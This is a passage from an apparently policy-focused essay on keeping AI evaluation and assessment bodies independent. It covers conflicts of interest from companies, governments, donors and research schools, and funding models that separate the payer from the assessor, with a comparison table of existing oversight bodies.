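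In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues are wary because the companies set the terms and there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish. Such evaluators could still provide excellent evidence to an international panel if their agreements with the companies allow it.

### States, donors and schools of research

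Rules about companies do not cover experts who depend on a government. The WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* bar experts from taking instructions from any government and require them to disclose anything that could create a conflict of interest. Disclosure lets readers see what pressures may affect an expert who has promised to act independently.

The Oxford plan's ban on current government employees goes further than the ban on company staff and is harder to justify. It could exclude nearly every candidate from a country where professors are civil servants, and the body would lose the wide membership that gives it legitimacy. Publishing members' government roles and keeping officials away from the text would restrict membership less.

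Philanthropic donors often have nothing to sell, but they can favour a view by funding researchers who already hold it. That view then gains staff and publications without anyone changing their mind. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a press report that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. A donor may also have investments in the field, which is the concern behind Ahmed's allegations about the UN Panel. Detecting this would require members to declare who funds their institutes as well as who pays them.

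One school of research may capture a scientific body even when no financial ties are involved. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another and neglect older work. Academics and safety researchers can be just as insular. One expert in *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that the AI safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia because much of the research the community values came from outside it. An assessment team with that prejudice could overlook good papers without noticing.

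Kalkar and colleagues worry about "ideological capture" of AI evaluation and think that current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks. They have a professional interest in the subject, since they work for organisations such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. They concede that how to gauge an ideological conflict needs more research. They advise making value judgements explicit and recording the evidence behind each finding.

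A simpler safeguard for an assessment body is the Oxford plan's norm that a report should include all credible positions on an issue. The body must then decide which positions are credible, so at least one person from outside the dominant school of thought should take part in that decision.

### Separating the payer from the assessor

Money can influence a body as well as its members. The risk is greatest when the organisation that pays also chooses the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to rate generously.

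One proposal is a common fund for evaluating AI systems. The law would require companies to pay into it, with larger fees for more complex work. One organisation would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose, assign and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund, and a public authority would approve its budget.

Several existing bodies already separate payment from judgement in part:

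| Body | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | Difficulty for an international AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States | Companies and brokers, by law | Fixed rules set the fees | It needs a legislature that can compel payment |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US environmental regulator and the motor industry | Separate committees for research and review, both independent of the sponsors | Both funders have to stay willing |
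| Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions | Meta, initially $130 million over six years | A trust holds the money and the members' contracts | It depends on one company to refill the trust |
| International Accord, on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The brands pay collectively | Companies can decline to join |

The Health Effects Institute is the closest match, because it produces science on a product whose makers help pay for the research. Having one committee oversee the research and another review it also gives some protection against a single school of thought dominating, if the committees draw on different people.

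An international body can't tax AI companies, so it would need voluntary funding. Governments could pay into a trust for several years at a time, and the trustees could refuse any gift with conditions attached. The UN Panel could then decide whether to spend the money on a meeting, translation or outside reviewers. The United Nations resolution allows this, since it already encourages voluntary contributions, but it doesn't ban conditions or limit how much one donor may give.

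Pooling contributions prevents a donor from paying for a favourite subject, but it doesn't protect a body from losing a large donor, as happened to the IPCC when the United States stopped contributing to its general fund. A cap on each donor's share would reduce that risk, although the body might have to turn away money. If no donor could provide more than a fifth of the total, the fund would need at least five donors, and the UN Panel has so far named four.
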